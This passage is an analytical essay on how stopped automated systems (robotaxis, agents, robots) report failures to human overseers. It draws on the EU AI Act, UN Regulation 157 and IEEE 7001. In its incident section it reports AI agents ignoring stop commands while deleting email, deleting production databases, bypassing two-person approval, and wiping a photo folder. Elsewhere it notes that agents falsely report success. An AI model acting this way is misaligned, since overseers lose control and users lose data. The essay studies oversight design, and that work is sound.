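| A cyclist or pedestrian is in the way | Wait until the path is clear |
| The car detects an obstacle that isn't there | Draw a path around it, or send someone |
| The connection is too poor | Escalate to a supervisor while the car looks for a place to stop |

An assistant with Waymo's 3D picture could probably recognize the second and third cases, because the cyclist and the false obstacle should both appear in it. A broken rule would not appear, so the assistant might draw nearly the same path again, and the car would reject it for the same reason. Zoox told Senator Markey that its assistants can also see which actions a car plans to take. This lets them tell in advance that a car will stay where it is, but not necessarily why.

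The car's software rejects a path when it fails a specific check, so the software could usually report which check failed. Four short codes would cover the cases in the table. Smith argues that vehicles' refusal of human advice has received too little attention, and no public data show how often it happens.

### The andon cord

Car factories have used a bare signal successfully for decades. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a problem pulls the *andon cord*. A board lights up to show which workstation needs help, but not what is wrong. A team leader walks over, looks at the problem and talks to the worker. If they can't solve it before the car reaches a fixed point, the line stops.

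The signal can be this simple because the leader is only a few steps away, knows the work and can see and touch the part. The worker is also there to explain what went wrong, so the cord only has to start a conversation, just as Deep Space 1's tone only had to prompt controllers to download a full report. When a driverless car stops in the street, there is usually nobody beside it who can do this, so the person helping has to rely on cameras and the car's question.

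A team leader also looks after only a handful of workers, who rarely need help at the same moment. Similarly, Waymo can have one assistant for every 43 cars because most cars don't need help at any given time. A power cut removes this advantage because it affects every car in the area at once. If all the workers on a line pulled their cords together, the leader would see a board full of lights that didn't show whom to help first or whether the calls had the same cause.

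Specific requests are more useful when many cars need help at once, even if each assistant could have identified the problem by looking. Waymo's new alert can detect a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights only because the requests identify the problem. If the cars reported only that they were stuck, the company would know that many needed help, but an assistant would have to check several cars' cameras to discover that the lights were out.

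## What transparency and human oversight require of a stopped system

A system can be fully open to inspection and still leave its overseer unable to act. Suppose an AI agent is paying a company's suppliers and stops twenty minutes before the bank's cutoff. The company has the agent's code, its instructions and a complete log of the run. But the log is as long as those in the handoff experiments and would take a person nearly an hour to read. The accountant on duty needs one line, such as "daily payment limit reached, 128 invoices unpaid, raise the limit or pay by hand".

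The manufacturer of a sealed laboratory centrifuge publishes nothing about its software, and the owner can't open any log. When the machine won't start, its display reads "door open, close it". The technician closes the door and the machine runs. The centrifuge's failure is legible even though the machine isn't transparent, which is the opposite of the payment agent's case.

Each property is useful where the other is not enough. If the door is already shut and the message stays on, a sensor has probably failed, and a repairer would want the log that the manufacturer withholds. The accountant's company will want the agent's full log next week, when it works out how to keep the agent from stopping for the same reason again.

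### The argument that a generic signal makes oversight nominal

Oversight is *nominal* when a human is formally in charge but can't decide any better than a fixed rule would. There is a simple argument that a generic signal has this effect:

1. To oversee a stopped system, a person has to choose an intervention, such as restarting it, repairing it, taking over its task or leaving it off.
2. The right intervention depends on why the system stopped.
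3. Unless the system reports the cause, the overseer can't learn it in time.

A generic signal doesn't indicate why the system stopped, so an overseer who receives one can choose the right intervention only by luck, which makes their oversight nominal.

The value of knowing the cause can be written down exactly. Let $V(a,c)$ be the value of intervention $a$ when the cause is $c$. Someone who knows only that there is trouble can at best pick the intervention with the highest average value. Someone who knows the cause can pick the best one for each case. The difference is

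$$D = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a V(a,c)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(a,c)\big],$$

which is never negative. The overseer with no other information makes the same choice every time the light comes on, so a rule printed on the casing would work just as well.

Take a warehouse robot that stops with a red light for one of two reasons. These invented figures give the cost of each intervention in minutes, with the harm from handling a damaged battery converted into minutes too:

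| Intervention | Jammed wheel (80% of stops) | Damaged battery (20%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free the wheel | 5 | 500 | 104 |
| Call an engineer | 60 | 60 | 60 |

An overseer who sees only the red light does best to call an engineer every time, which takes 60 minutes. An overseer who knows the cause frees the wheel when it has jammed and calls the engineer otherwise, which takes an average of $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 60 = 16$ minutes. $D$ is therefore $60 - 16 = 44$ minutes per stop.

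### Whether stopping is already enough control

One could reject the first premise because reliable stopping is itself a form of control. A manager who switches off a misbehaving agent prevents further harm without knowing why it misbehaved. The EU's AI Act treats the ability to stop a system as part of oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that a human overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk system so that it halts in a safe state.

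This is a good objection for systems that are still running. But once a system has stopped, leaving it off is one of the interventions the overseer has to choose from, and it can be the wrong one. During the San Francisco power cut, robotaxis stopped at intersections as designed, and some blocked firefighters.

A stop also has to return control to a person. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly documented incidents into twelve types of failure between people and AI agents. One type, *intervention or handoff failure*, covers 42 incidents in which somebody recognized a problem, but an attempt to stop the agent, override it, escalate or transfer the task to a human did not restore human control. In 25 of these the agent had low autonomy, meaning a person took part at each step, and in 17 it had high autonomy and led the work itself.

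In one high-autonomy case, a director at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent start mass-deleting her email. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept deleting. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages. In another case, an Australian telecommunications company's software kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

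A separate category, *no timely intervention*, covers 60 incidents in which the problem was visible but nobody had a real chance to act before the harm occurred. The agent had high autonomy in 54 of them. A coding agent deleted one company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Nobody could have read a failure report and reacted in that time.

Wang and colleagues' examples of intervention or handoff failure involve agents that carried on, rather than agents that stopped without explaining why. This is weak evidence that unexplained stops are rare, because the collection includes only incidents that had negative consequences and attracted public reports. An agent that halts overnight and takes up an hour of an engineer's time the next morning is rarely reported publicly. The researchers also caution that their counts don't estimate how often each failure occurs.

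The search also missed some incidents. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over, 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests it missed about 230. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of types is more reliable than the counts. The two databases behind the study don't record how autonomous the agent was, or how many actions separated the last human input from the harm. Measuring the harm from unexplained stops would also require a record of what the agent reported about the cause.

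### Responses that are safe whatever the cause

The second premise fails when one response is acceptable for every possible cause, such as calling an engineer to the warehouse robot. Spacecraft designers rely on the same idea when they build a safe mode that works for faults nobody foresaw. A designer can reasonably choose a generic signal for such a system.

The overseer loses an average of 44 minutes per stop by not knowing the cause. This hardly matters for a robot that stops once a month. But a warehouse with 100 stops a day would lose about 73 hours of working time daily, and its staff would probably start freeing wheels without waiting for the engineer. That would be the right fix four times in five, so the habit could be hard to break before somebody handles a damaged battery.

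Some systems have no such response. The pilots of Flight 447 could not leave the aircraft as it was and wait for advice. Other responses, such as switching off a robot that was bringing a patient's medicine, are safe for the machine but not for the people who depend on it.

### Overseers who can find the cause themselves

The third premise leaves out other information an overseer may have. Robotaxi assistants can watch live video, and an engineer can search a log. The accountant could also use a language model to read the payment agent's log, which would take seconds instead of an hour.

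The model's diagnosis could be wrong, though. In the tests of failure attribution, even the best models missed the faulty step in most long runs. The model would help more if it quoted the lines it relied on, because the accountant could read those few lines in twenty minutes and judge whether they supported the diagnosis.

A view of the system also helps only people who are watching it. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had used the Autopilot driving system regularly for months. On his last trip, Autopilot was engaged for 37 of 41 minutes before the car drove under a truck. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. A driver in that position can see the whole road but may have taken in little of it. The overseer of a system that usually works well is therefore more likely to need a report of what has just happened.

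Wang and colleagues classify 38 incidents under *limited visibility*, in which users couldn't tell what an agent was doing, had done or planned to do. In one, a user asked Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a computer, to tidy a desktop. The user couldn't see which files the agent was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

Despite these objections, a generic signal still leaves human oversight in name only in some cases. This happens when the possible causes call for different interventions, no single intervention is acceptable for all of them, and the overseer can't tell them apart in time. The overseer may not need a full diagnosis, and the missing information doesn't have to come from the system. A camera image may be enough to distinguish the causes, or a precise request may let the overseer act without knowing which cause applies.

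### When people believe a wrong diagnosis

A system that reports a cause can also make matters worse, because people may believe it when it is wrong. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), an account of how engineers drafted a transparency standard, lists over-confidence among the problems they faced. It cites research in which tools for explaining a model made people too confident in it, and warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to put unwarranted trust in an automated system.

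LeMasurier and colleagues' experiment with the screw-picking robot showed that even a true message can mislead people. The experiment didn't test whether a false message would mislead more of them, but it might.

A rough model shows how accurate a diagnosis has to be to do more good than harm. Suppose that an overseer always acts on the cause the system names, which is correct with probability $a$. Given only a generic signal, the overseer finds the cause with probability $g$. A mistake after a confident report costs $k$ times as much as a mistake after a guess, because someone who believes a diagnosis takes longer to abandon it. Naming the cause is better on average if

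$$k(1-a) < 1-g, \quad \text{or} \quad a > 1 - \frac{1-g}{k}.$$

In LeMasurier and colleagues' experiment, people given a generic signal were right about 39% of the time. If believing a wrong diagnosis is as harmful as a mistake made with only a generic signal, a diagnosis that is right more than 39% of the time is an improvement. If it is twice as harmful, the diagnosis has to be right about 70% of the time, and if it is five times as harmful, about 88%. An overseer who checks the diagnosis before acting could accept lower accuracy.

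A natural reply to the objection is that a report can include its evidence and confidence. The robot could report "no screw visible, bin probably empty (70%), please look inside" instead of "the bin is empty". The overseer can then check the claim quickly. The software could also use the inequality as a rule, naming a cause only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise listing the checks that failed.

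This works only if the confidence figures are *calibrated*, so that causes reported at 70% are correct about 70% of the time. A system's own estimate is a poor basis for these figures, since agents can report success on tasks they have failed. A developer could instead calculate them from how often similar diagnoses proved correct, although a new kind of fault has no past diagnoses to count.

Showing the evidence doesn't ensure that anyone will examine it. Wang and colleagues warn that people can come to approve requests without checking them. The remote assistant in the Austin school bus case was asked a clear question and still gave the wrong answer.

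The transparency standard's drafters disagreed about whether a system should supply an explanation or only a log. According to Winfield and colleagues, an explanation contains the system's interpretation of events, which can introduce bias or error. A log avoids this but leaves the interpretation to the reader, who may not have time for it. Keeping observations separate from conclusions, as the sample ticket does, is a sensible compromise.

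The AI Act addresses over-reliance partly by requiring that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, it also requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. A two-person rule can fail if software takes the place of one of the people. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person approval for production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

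### What the EU's AI Act requires

Neither of the Act's main articles on transparency and oversight expressly requires a system to tell its overseer why it has failed. Both apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *Article 13*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I.

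The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a system to be transparent enough for *deployers*, the organizations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Most of the article concerns the instructions for use, which must describe the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, and the measures for human oversight. They must also describe how to collect and interpret the logs "where relevant", and the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable". A provider could meet a good part of this with a well-written manual before the system has ever failed.

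Article 14 comes closer to a duty to report the cause. It requires that overseers can monitor a system, which includes "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A red light may be enough to detect a dysfunction, but addressing it can require knowing the cause. A provider who supplies only the light has therefore arguably not enabled overseers to do what the article requires. They must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly, and a failure signal is arguably an output.

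The duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue against this reading that training, a troubleshooting guide or an engineer on call is enough. The article defines the human's power to stop the system much more clearly than what the system must report when it stops on its own. Courts have had little chance to settle the question because these duties don't apply yet.

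### What UN rules require when a car hands back control

Rules for automated driving are more detailed about the moment of handoff. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in their lane at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. Its first version took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties.

When such a car can no longer drive itself, it issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over. The 2023 text sets out the sequence:

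1. The car gives a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both, and keeps driving.
2. After four seconds at the latest, the demand becomes more insistent. If the car is moving, it must include a vibration or another signal that the driver can feel.
3. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a maneuver to bring itself to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand, unless there is a severe failure.

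The car must instruct the driver "in an intuitive and unambiguous way" to take over, with a picture of hands and a steering control. Explanatory text is optional. If there is a failure in the system, the car must give at least a visual signal, but these provisions do not require the signal to identify the failure.

The car's data recorder, however, must store a reason for each transition demand, which people can examine later. The regulation lists eight reasons, including a planned event such as a highway exit, an unplanned event such as roadworks, an unbelted driver and a system failure. The car therefore has to identify, in broad terms, why it is handing over, but it does not have to show the driver more than the picture of the hands and the wheel.

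This choice is defensible for the first few seconds, because the driver should take the wheel whatever the cause. There is also little time to explain. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 meters in ten seconds, and the full spoken explanation from the household-robot study would take up nearly all of that time.

Once the driver takes over, the cause can matter a great deal. According to the regulation, severe vehicle failures such as a failed braking system or a sudden loss of tire pressure would also affect manual driving. A driver with failing brakes needs to respond differently from one who has reached the end of the marked lanes. "Take over, brakes failing" takes less than two seconds to say. A separate dashboard light might warn of the same fault, but the driver would then have to connect two signals while steering.

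Newer UN rules cover fully autonomous driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had adopted common safety requirements for such vehicles and a shared method for validating them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) says the text becomes UN Regulation 185 and that late changes affected its provisions on fallback and data recording. Under the formal notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the regulation will bind parties that don't object or opt out.

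In its response, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation (FIA) argues that the role of the *fallback user*, the person who may have to take over, must be transparent. It also warns regulators not to underestimate the demands on people who supervise automated systems.

### What IEEE 7001 requires

The engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, in 2021. Winfield and colleagues report that the draft defines transparency as an honest transfer of information about the causes of a system's behavior, in a form meaningful to the recipient. This definition is close to failure legibility but sets no time limit.

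The draft sets separate levels for five groups of people. In the summary for robots, these are the levels for users and accident investigators:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
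| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if...?" | A log that also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualizing the log |

Level 3 for users comes closest to requiring a system to report a cause. A person could ask a robot why it had stopped and get an answer in words. But the robot has to answer only when someone asks, and "I stopped because I detected a drop" might satisfy the requirement without helping anyone find the flour on the sensor.

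No designer has to reach that level. A system complies with the draft if it meets level 1 for one of the five groups, so a robot with a suitable manual would pass. The drafters intended designers to choose higher levels according to risk, but in 2021 they thought robots could not yet reach levels 3 and 4 for users. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the final standard similarly, with five levels for each group and a need for users to understand what a system is doing and why.

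Winfield and colleagues describe an imaginary company that designs a cleaning robot for hospitals, an example very close to the vacuum cleaner in the kitchen. The company decides that users need a manual and an interactive guide, but no "why" function. The robot has few behaviors, which lights and sounds can indicate. Its log has to record high-level decisions but not the reasons for them. If this robot stopped across a hospital corridor with a red light on, it could comply fully with its specification, and a nurse might still have to work out how to move it. Whether the nurse succeeded would depend on whether the lights distinguished the faults that need different responses, and on whether the nurse had time to consult the guide.

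The three sets of rules differ in what they require, but none expressly requires the system to state the cause to the person who has to act:

| Rule | What the person must receive | What the system must record |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Instructions, and the means to monitor, interpret, override and stop the system | Article 13 requires instructions on using the logs where relevant |
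| UN Regulation 157, 2023 text | A signal and an instruction to take over | The type of reason for each transition demand |
| IEEE 7001, draft | Depends on the chosen level, from a manual to answers on request | Depends on the chosen level, up to the reasons for decisions |

### Testing whether an overseer can act

Requiring every system to state the cause of every failure would be a poor remedy. It would encourage guesses from systems that have detected a problem but not diagnosed it. It would also lengthen messages such as the transition demand, where the first action is always the same.

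Regulators could instead test how well overseers respond when a system stops. Wang and colleagues propose evaluating an agent by keeping the model and task fixed, varying how much the agent does between points of human involvement, and checking whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure. An evaluator could test stopped systems in a similar way by staging a range of faults, giving overseers the signal and whatever cameras or logs they normally have, and measuring how often they choose the right intervention in time.

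The evaluator should compare these overseers with the best fixed rule. In the warehouse, that rule is to always call an engineer, which takes 60 minutes per stop. Perfect knowledge of the cause would reduce this to 16. Overseers who average 58 minutes barely improve on the rule, however much information the manufacturer publishes. If a better message reduces their average to 25, they have closed about four-fifths of the gap between the rule and perfect knowledge. The test should include faults that the system misdiagnoses, because otherwise overseers who follow every report would look as capable as those who check them.
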